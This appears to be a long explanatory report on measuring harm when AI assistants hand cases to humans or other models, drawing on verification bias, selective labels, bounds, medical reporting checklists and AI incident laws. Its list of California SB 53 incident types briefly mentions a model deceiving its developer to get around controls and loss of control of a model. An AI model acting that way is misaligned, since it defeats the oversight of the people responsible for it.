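The columns differ in the kind of model that supplied the predictions and keeping probabilities. Random forests average many decision trees, and the last two columns use a blend of several flexible models. With flexible models, the doubly robust intervals contained the true value as often as they should and were half as wide as those from weighting. Prediction alone gave very narrow intervals around the wrong value, which is the most dangerous kind of error because readers can mistake it for precision. The doubly robust method needs at least one of its two models to be good. With simple linear models, neither could match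 the real pattern, and the interval missed the true value every time.

They also tried it on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images and a score that rewards well-judged probabilities. The true difference between the strict and lax settings of one classifier, described earlier, was zero, and the estimated interval, −0.005 to 0.018, included it. The interval also correctly included zero when two versions of one classifier abstained partly at random. When the underlying classifiers really differed, by 0.029, the interval was 0.028 to 0.051, which excluded zero but barely contained the true difference.

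The first of these successes was partly luck. The method shouldn't work when some pictures have no chance of an answer, as was the case here because the classifier abstained by a fixed rule. The researchers explain that the two settings abstained on similar pictures and would have scored about equally well on them, so the errors roughly cancelled.

### Where the two conditions fail

All of these estimates rest on two conditions. The first is that results are missing at random, which means that among cases that look the same to the analyst, the ones the assistant handed off would have gone no better or worse with it than the ones it kept. Despite the name, the handoffs themselves don't have to be random. The second condition, positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of being kept.

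Choe and colleagues prove that the first condition holds whenever the test data is independent of the classifier's training data. The classifier uses only the picture to determine whether to abstain, and the evaluator has the same picture, so the choice doesn't depend on anything hidden from the evaluator.

In customer service, the log often omits something that affects both whether a case is handed off and how well the assistant would have handled it. Users can ask for a person for reasons that may not appear in the log. A patient may ask for the nurse because he feels much worse than his message suggests. A shopper may ask for a clerk because the assistant gave her a wrong answer last week, when she was using a different account. In both examples, the request would look ordinary in the log, but the assistant would probably have done worse than usual.

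A small difference in risk between the handed-off and kept difficult cases would change the answer. The 2.4% estimate assumes that the assistant would have harmed 10% of the people whose difficult cases it handed off, the same share as in the difficult cases it kept. If the handed-off cases were a quarter riskier, at 12.5%, the no-handoff rate would be 2.8%, and the handoffs would have made no difference. If they were twice as risky, the rate would be 4.0%, and the handoffs would have prevented about 12 harms. We can't tell from the kept cases which of these risks is closer to the truth.

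When the assistant initiates handoffs, randomly choosing some of those cases for it to keep prevents unrecorded reasons for the handoffs from biasing the estimate, because chance alone decides which cases it keeps. This is much harder to justify when users have asked for a person. For those users, it is better to run the assistant in the background without showing them its replies.

Positivity fails when a company hands off every case on a topic. If 30 of the 200 difficult cases are about chest pain and the clinic sends all 30 to a nurse, their probability of being kept is zero, and there are no kept chest pain cases to weight. An analyst who sees only the label "difficult" may not notice, because the log still shows that the assistant kept 40 of 200 difficult cases and the formula still gives 2.4%, even though none of the kept cases is about chest pain.

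The honest option is to leave those 30 chest pain cases out of the estimate and report the omission. The assistant kept 40 of the other 170 difficult cases, so the estimate for the remaining 970 cases is 4/0.95 + 4 × 170/40 = 21.2 harms, or 2.2%. This estimate does not cover how the assistant would handle chest pain.

Results are also hard to estimate for topics that the assistant nearly always hands off. If it keeps one case in a hundred, each harm in a kept case counts as a hundred, so a single accident can dominate the estimate. In Choe and colleagues' simulation, the intervals became unreliable once the probability of being kept fell below 0.2 for some points. The threshold will differ for other data.

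Even a good estimate can go out of date because a policy can change how people behave, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out for decisions such as bail and lending. Patients who learn that the words "chest pain" get them a nurse within minutes may start to use them for heartburn. A weight calculated before that change would no longer fit the mix of cases.

### Verification bias and selective labels

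Doctors faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. To learn how well a blood test detects prostate cancer, researchers need to know which men have cancer. But as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above some threshold. The test result therefore determines which men's true condition researchers learn, and the resulting error is called verification bias.

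In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men who take such a test, 100 have cancer. The test is positive for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy men. Doctors take biopsies from all 150 men with positive results and from a random tenth (85) of the 850 men with negative results, and they find cancer in 4 of the 85. If researchers count only the men who had biopsies, the test seems to have detected 60 of 64 cancers, or 94%, when it really detected 60 of 100, or 60%.

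*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction proposed by Begg and Greenes, in which researchers use the proportions with and without the disease among verified patients to estimate the numbers among the unverified. Here, 4 in 85 becomes 40 in 850, so the test detected 60 of 100 cancers. The arithmetic is the same as for the assistant, with a biopsy in place of a kept case and a weight of 10 for each man with a negative result.

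It also has the same weakness. If the biopsies had found 2 cancers among the 85 men instead of 4, the corrected figure would have been 75%, and with 6 it would have been 50%. The prostate paper found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, as in this example. Newer corrections also involve a trade-off between bias and precision. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reports that one earlier method had little bias but larger standard errors than its rivals.

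Researchers also often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, which found verification bias in 54% of them.

The equivalent in the courts is the selective-labels problem. Researchers can see whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases him. They therefore lack outcomes for everyone the judge detained when they test whether an algorithm would decide better. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data come from the decision system researchers are trying to improve.

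Judges may also notice things that no dataset records, such as how a defendant behaves in court, which breaks the first condition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers for this situation, and a single answer only under conditions like the two above. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when there are no hidden factors. They suggest using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing results. A clinic whose staff always take over chest pain cases, for example, might count them as cases the assistant would get wrong. This seems risky for service data, because a consistent rule may reflect the clinic's insurance policy and not the assistant's ability.

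### Learning from differences between policies

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) deals with hidden factors by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Its method, called contraction, starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm then chooses which of them to detain until the share released matches a stricter judge's. If both judges receive similar defendants, researchers can compare the resulting crime rates without guessing what any detained person would have done.

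A company can create its own lenient and strict judges by running one assistant at two handoff settings and randomly assigning conversations to them. Suppose each setting receives 1,000 cases. The strict one keeps 800, with 8 harms, and the lenient one keeps 900, with 16. If the lenient setting keeps every case the strict one would, the extra 100 cases account for about 8 more harms, a rate of 8%. The company can estimate this rate without knowing why the strict setting hands those cases off. But the harms actually occur, so this method too is suitable only for cases where mistakes do little damage. It also can't estimate the harm rate for the 100 cases that both settings hand off.

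Random assignment can help show whether AI advice improves human decisions without any estimate for individual handed-off cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random half of the cases, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to demand cash bail or release the person without it. The data can't show how many people had to post bail unnecessarily, since nobody knows what those people would have done if released without it. But because the assignment was random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge released 20 more such people in one group, she must have demanded unnecessary bail from about 20 fewer in that group.

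The same reasoning applies to the two versions of the assistant from the start of the report, if they differ only in when they hand off and receive comparable cases. Version 1 finished 792 cases without harm and version 2 finished 597. Version 2 therefore handed off 195 more cases that the assistant would have finished safely, to avoid causing 5 harms itself. The company can work this out without knowing how many safe cases either version handed off in total. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how well the staff handled the extra cases.

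In the Wisconsin study, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also set limits on how well the algorithm would have done by itself. It would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, whatever the unobserved outcomes were. They describe these results as an illustration from interim data. The limits are narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often, and the two disagreed in slightly more than 30% of the cases the judge decided alone.

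### Bounds when nobody knows

Sometimes a company publishes only its kept cases and its coverage. An outsider can't follow up with anyone, run the assistant or check how it chooses cases, but she can still calculate the best and worst possible results.

As with assistants A and B earlier, the no-handoff rate is lowest if none of the 200 handed-off cases would have ended in harm and highest if all of them would. With 8 harms among the kept cases, that gives a range of 8 to 208 in 1,000, or 0.8% to 20.8%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives such limits for any event with missing outcomes. In the terms used here:

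lowest possible rate = coverage × kept-case rate

highest possible rate = coverage × kept-case rate + (1 − coverage)

The range is always as wide as the share of cases handed off, here 20 percentage points, so higher coverage narrows it but more traffic doesn't. If the assistant had handed off only 10 of 1,000 cases, with 8 harms among the rest, the range would be 0.8% to 1.8%, which is narrow enough for many decisions. The same limits apply to the all-case rate if the outsider knows nothing about what happened after the handoffs.

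A range of 0.8% to 20.8% is rarely very useful. Its upper end assumes the assistant would have harmed all 200 people, including those who only wanted to change an address. An analyst can narrow the range with assumptions, as long as she states them. To use the assumptions in the last two rows below, she also needs the company to publish its kept cases by type.

| Assumption about the 200 handed-off cases, had the assistant finished them | Harms among the 200 | No-handoff rate |
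|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 200 | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| At least as risky as the average kept case | 2 to 200 | 1.0% to 20.8% |
| Also, no more than 30% would end in harm | 2 to 60 | 1.0% to 6.8% |
| Between one and two times as risky as kept cases of the same type | 16.2 to 32.4 | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Exactly as risky as kept cases of the same type | 16.2 | 2.4% |

The last row uses the missing-at-random assumption and gives the same answer as weighting. Manski calls that assumption non-refutable, since no amount of data on the kept cases could contradict it. He also describes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. A reader may reject the last row's assumption and still accept the fourth's. Even the second row's assumption would be false for an assistant at a bank that sends all its easy address changes to clerks.

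These ranges don't account for chance variation. The last two rows treat the observed rate of 4 harms in 40 difficult cases as exact, so their limits are less certain than they appear in the table.

The analyst can use different methods for different cases. At the clinic, she could use weighting for the 970 cases that had some chance of being kept, which gives 21.2 harms, and assume anywhere from 0 to 30 harms among the 30 chest-pain cases. The no-handoff rate is then between 2.1% and 5.1%, before accounting for chance. If the clinic's director needs a narrower range before running the assistant overnight, she can have it answer the chest-pain messages without showing patients the replies, and ask a doctor to review them.

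## What reporting rules require and what a full report contains

After a company traces its handed-off cases, it still has to publish the results in a form readers can use. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because patients drop out of trials and some test results are unreadable. Their reporting rules are a good model for reports on AI assistants, although many studies don't follow them.

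### Patients who drop out and tests that fail

In a drug trial, the patients who stop taking the drug are often the sickest. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo. Twenty patients stop taking the drug because they feel worse, and 10 of them die. Of the 80 who continue, 8 die. In the placebo group, 18 of 100 die. If the researchers count only the drug patients who continued, the death rate is 10% with the drug and 18% with the placebo. If they count everyone they assigned to the drug, the rate is 18% in both groups.

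Intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in her randomly assigned group, whether or not she takes the drug. The result shows a doctor what to expect from prescribing the drug, given that some patients will stop taking it. It doesn't show what would have happened if every patient had kept taking it, just as the all-case rate doesn't show what an assistant would have done without handoffs.

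Trial reports follow a checklist called CONSORT, which includes a diagram of how many patients entered each stage and how many left. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds items for trials of AI systems. Researchers have to explain, for instance, how they handled poor-quality or missing inputs and how the system's output contributed to decisions. A trial of an AI system that reads eye scans would have to account for the scans the system couldn't read.

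*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic test study should contain. Researchers should state how they dealt with indeterminate results and missing data, compare the test's results with the true diagnoses in a table, and give margins of error. They should also include a diagram of how patients moved through the study, so readers can see where any dropped out.

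Data on a CT scan for bladder cancer, reworked in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), show how much excluding inconclusive results can change a test's reported accuracy. The scan failed for technical reasons in 5 of 747 cases. The original researchers left those 5 out, which was reasonable because the failures had nothing to do with whether the patient had cancer. Another 111 scans (15%) were readable but inconclusive. The scan was right 99% of the time when these were excluded, but it gave a correct answer in only 84% of all 742 valid scans. Shinkins and colleagues call the share of results that enter the accuracy calculation, here 85%, the "test yield", which is the same idea as coverage.

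Doctors would still have to examine the patients with inconclusive scans, much as if those scans had been positive. When the inconclusive scans were counted as positive, only 58% of the patients with positive scans had cancer, compared with 99% when the inconclusive scans were left out.

A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results. According to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, fewer than 20% of 114 studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019 explained how they had handled inconclusive results. Bossuyt and colleagues acknowledge that the first STARD checklist, from 2003, improved reports by an average of only 1.4 items.

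### Coronary scans that nobody could read

Coronary CT angiography is a scan that looks for narrowed arteries in the heart. Calcium in the arteries can make the images unreadable, and researchers have handled such scans in many different ways. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) examined how much this choice affects the results in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*. They found 120 suitable studies that had all checked the scan against conventional angiography, an X-ray taken after doctors inject dye into the arteries. Only 26 of these, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate the results both with and without the unreadable scans.

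The usual table for such a study has two rows, for positive and negative scans, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. Schuetz and colleagues added a third row for unreadable scans. They counted an unreadable scan as a missed diagnosis if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not, a rule they call "intention to diagnose".

| | Unreadable scans left out | Unreadable scans counted as errors |
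|---|---|---|
| Share of diseased patients detected (sensitivity) | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The share of diseased patients that the scan missed rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. The likelihood ratios measure how much a result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease. If a patient has a 50% chance of disease before the scan, a negative result lowers it to about 2% when unreadable scans are excluded and about 8% when they are included. A positive result raises it to 90% and 81%, respectively.

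The effect can be larger in patients with worse arteries. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) covered candidates for a heart-valve replacement. Of 285 vessels, 78 were unreadable, and including them lowered the scan's accuracy from 87% to 66%.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that counting unreadable scans as errors makes a test look worse than it is. They simulated a test that detects 70% of diseased patients and gives an unreadable result 10% of the time, regardless of disease. Leaving out the unreadable results gave almost exactly 70%, while counting them as errors, known as the intention-to-diagnose rule, gave about 61%. Leaving them out is accurate only if results are missing at random, which weighting also assumes. If scans are more often unreadable in patients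 whose disease is hardest to see, leaving them out will make the test look better than it is.

Ma and colleagues also applied several rules to the 26 heart studies, with a slightly different statistical model:

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Diseased patients detected | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
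| Count as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

If the assumption holds, leaving out unreadable scans is right for someone who wants to know how accurate readable scans are. But a hospital deciding whether to offer the scan also has to plan for the patients whose scans are unreadable. If its doctors send all of those patients for conventional angiography, the second row best describes its service. The scan then misses few diseased patients but fails to clear about a quarter of the healthy ones. Shinkins and colleagues likewise recommend analysing results according to how doctors will use the test. The researchers could compare these rules only because 26 studies had published the number of unreadable scans in patients with and without the disease.

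### The rules for AI incidents

AI companies face no comparable requirement for their performance figures. The main new laws require them to tell authorities about individual serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define these incidents. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind most chat assistants.

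| | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Harm after a handoff | Exposure figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Covered if the system led to it "directly or indirectly" | Not required |
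| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | As above, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | Covered on similar terms | Not required |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if it belongs to one of the four kinds | Not required |
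| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | As for SB 53 | Not required |

The EU definition fits handoffs best because it includes indirect harm and sets no time limit between the system's mistake and the harm. It covers the collapse of the man with the blood-pressure tablets, since the assistant's advice contributed to it.

His case might still go unreported. The duty covers only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring and emergency triage but not ordinary customer-service assistants. It will take practical effect only when the Act's rules for those systems apply. If the clinic's assistant counts as a medical device, separate EU device rules govern most of the reporting. Reporting also depends on the provider learning of the collapse and seeing a likely link to its system, which may not happen if the clinic blamed the nurse.

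The company behind the underlying model is even further from the patient. The Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice explains how they can comply. But they may see neither the clinic's records nor the nurse's reply. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm.

SB 53 is aimed at much rarer events. A frontier model, under this law, is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The four kinds of incident are:

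- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

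Wrong advice about tablets is not on this list, whether the assistant keeps the case or hands it off. A handoff could matter if, for example, an agent got out of control and someone was injured after an engineer took over. The injury would probably count if the loss of control caused it. New York's law originally had its own thresholds, including 100 deaths or serious injuries, but its final version adopts California's definition.

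Like the US order on driver-assistance crashes, these rules do not require a company to state how much people used its system. Even if all 28 harms in the 1,000-case example were reportable, the authority would not learn the total number of cases or that the assistant had kept 800 of them.

### Gaps in the incident rules

A successful handoff can keep a mistake out of the record. If the nurse notices the wrong dose and corrects it in time, no harm occurs and the EU definition doesn't apply, even though the assistant's advice was as dangerous as in the case of the man who collapsed. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of such near misses among the unsolved problems of incident reporting. A law can cover some events before they cause harm, as California's provision on deceptive models does.

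It is also unclear whether a repeated mistake counts as one incident or several. If an assistant gives 40 patients the same wrong dose, one company might report one incident and another might report 40. Sidhu and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it. The simplest way to calculate a rate is to divide the number of patients harmed by the total number who used the service.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form that would help with some of these difficulties. A company files an initial report and later adds follow-ups under the same number, which suits harms that take weeks to understand. The company marks dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. If several AI systems contributed to the incident, the company fills in the details for each, so a fallback model could have its own entry.

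The form has no entry for a nurse or clerk who took over, though the company could mention one in its description of the causes. It also has no field for the number of cases in which the incident could have occurred. Two more questions would fill these gaps: who took over before the harm and what that person knew, and how many cases the service received in the same period.

Companies would also need a way for staff to report harm to them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

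Rules for performance figures are weaker still. The reject rate entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is only a suggestion. It defines the rate as rejected queries divided by all queries, which is a useful start because the denominator includes the rejected ones. But a query counts as rejected only if the model explicitly refuses to answer. If an assistant transfers 200 of 1,000 messages and explicitly refuses 12 of those 200, its reject rate is 1.2%, although it handed off 20% of the messages. The entry also recommends reporting harm rates, but it doesn't specifically recommend reporting what happened to the rejected queries.

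### A report on one page

A clinic could publish most of the missing information on one page. The example below treats the 1,000 cases from the start of the report as those the clinic's assistant handled in one quarter. It keeps the same totals and adds hypothetical details.

| Who finished the case | Type of case or reason for handoff | Cases | Outcome known | Harms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
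| Assistant | Routine | 760 | 753 | 4 |
| Assistant | Difficult | 40 | 39 | 4 |
| Nurse | Topic always handed off, such as chest pain | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Nurse | Assistant was unsure | 80 | 77 | 9 |
| Nurse | Patient asked for a person | 40 | 38 | 3 |
| Another model | Safety filter flagged the message | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Nobody | Patient left the queue or got no answer | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **980** | **28** |

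Like the flow diagram in a medical study, the table counts every case exactly once. The row for patients who reached nobody would be easy to leave out, since no staff member dealt with them. That row has the highest harm rate, 3 of the 15 patients the clinic traced, and the poorest follow-up. The rate is very uncertain with so few patients, but it gives the clinic a good reason to look at its queue.

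The rest of the page gives the rates and the rules behind them:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One case is one patient's conversation. A transfer does not start a new case. |
| Coverage | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Kept-case rate | 8 of 800, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.4% to 2.0%). If all 8 untraced patients came to harm: 2.0% |
| All-case rate | 28 of 1,000, or 2.8% (95% interval 1.9% to 4.0%). If all 20 untraced patients came to harm: 4.8% |
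| Time limit | Harm within 30 days of the conversation counts if reviewers judge that an answer or a delay probably contributed. Of the 28 harms, 11 occurred within 1 day and 19 within 7 days. |
| Assistant's part in harm after a handoff | In 6 of 20 harms, the assistant had given wrong advice before the handoff. |
| Handoff decisions | Reviewers read random samples of 100 kept and 100 handed-off cases. They found 3 missed handoffs and 25 needless ones. |
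| Changes | Same assistant and fallback model all quarter. Time limit extended from 7 to 30 days on 1 July. |

The two kinds of uncertainty need separate figures. The 95% intervals allow for chance but assume that none of the untraced patients were harmed, while the higher rates assume that all of them were. If the clinic also publishes a no-handoff rate, it should label the rate as an estimate and name the method.

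The change of time limit needs a small table of its own:

| Quarter | All-case rate, 7-day limit (old) | All-case rate, 30-day limit (new) |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| July to September | 1.9% | 2.8% |

If the clinic published only the rate under the limit in force at the time, readers would see a rise from 2.2% to 2.8% and think the service had become more dangerous, even though the rate fell under either limit applied throughout. Publishing old and new figures side by side would also have helped readers of Fin's resolution rate, whose denominator Intercom changed in mid-2026.

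This information may be spread across more than one company. The assistant's provider can usually count the handoffs and the reasons for them, while the clinic knows what its nurses did and can contact its patients. A contract between them could require each to supply its part.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Following up patients means linking what they told an assistant to what happened to them later. Both are sensitive, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. The published page contains only counts, but in a small town, neighbours might guess who the patients were from "3 harms among 30 patients with chest pain". To reduce this risk, the clinic could combine the three rows for the nurse into one, with 150 cases and 15 harms, or publish once a year. It could also follow up a random sample of patients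 who consent, provided it counts those who refuse as untraced.

A company can fill in the number of handoffs from its logs, but it has to pay people to find out what happened afterwards. As shown earlier, tracing 50 handed-off cases can be enough to reveal a serious problem. Kept cases cost more to check because harm is rarer among them, so the company has to check more of them. If the clinic phoned 300 of those patients and found no harm, it could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%.

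A company with a million cases doesn't need a much larger sample than one with ten thousand, so the burden is heaviest for small companies. It would be sensible to require thorough follow-up only where a mistake could do serious harm. A shop whose assistant tracks parcels could publish its handoff counts and a small sample of results.

Companies may also object that competitors would learn how often their assistants need help, or that attackers would learn what triggers a safety filter. They can avoid most of this by giving broad reasons in the report, such as "safety filter flagged the message", and sharing the details only with a regulator. Companies would find it hard to justify keeping secret the share of cases that an assistant hands off, since Anthropic already publishes how often Fable falls back to another model.

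Existing disclosure is also a poor substitute. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the EU AI Act, serious-incident reports on high-risk systems go to authorities, not the public. The paper compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which companies must tell US investors about important risks. In half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk beforehand and did not mention it in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Investor filings are meant to cover risks to the company, so it isn't surprising that they miss many harms to other people.

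Some evidence suggests that publication can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mine injuries are easier to count than the effects of bad advice, so the benefit for AI assistants could be smaller.

### Pressure to hand off less

The most worrying objection is that a published coverage figure could become a target, as a resolution rate can. A manager who sees 80% may want 90% next quarter, even if that means fewer necessary handoffs.

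The sample of handoff decisions is meant to detect this. In the example, 3 of 100 sampled kept cases should have gone to someone else, which suggests about 24 missed handoffs among all 800. Suppose the clinic raises coverage to 90% by keeping another 100 cases that all needed a nurse. The 900 kept cases would then include about 124 missed handoffs, and a new sample of 100 would contain around 14 instead of 3. The all-case rate would probably rise too, but harm is rare enough that it might take several quarters to tell the increase from chance.

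This safeguard works only if the reviewers are willing to find fault. Reviewers who report to the manager with the 90% target may decide that a borderline message didn't need a nurse, so someone outside the clinic should read at least part of the sample without knowing which cases the assistant kept.
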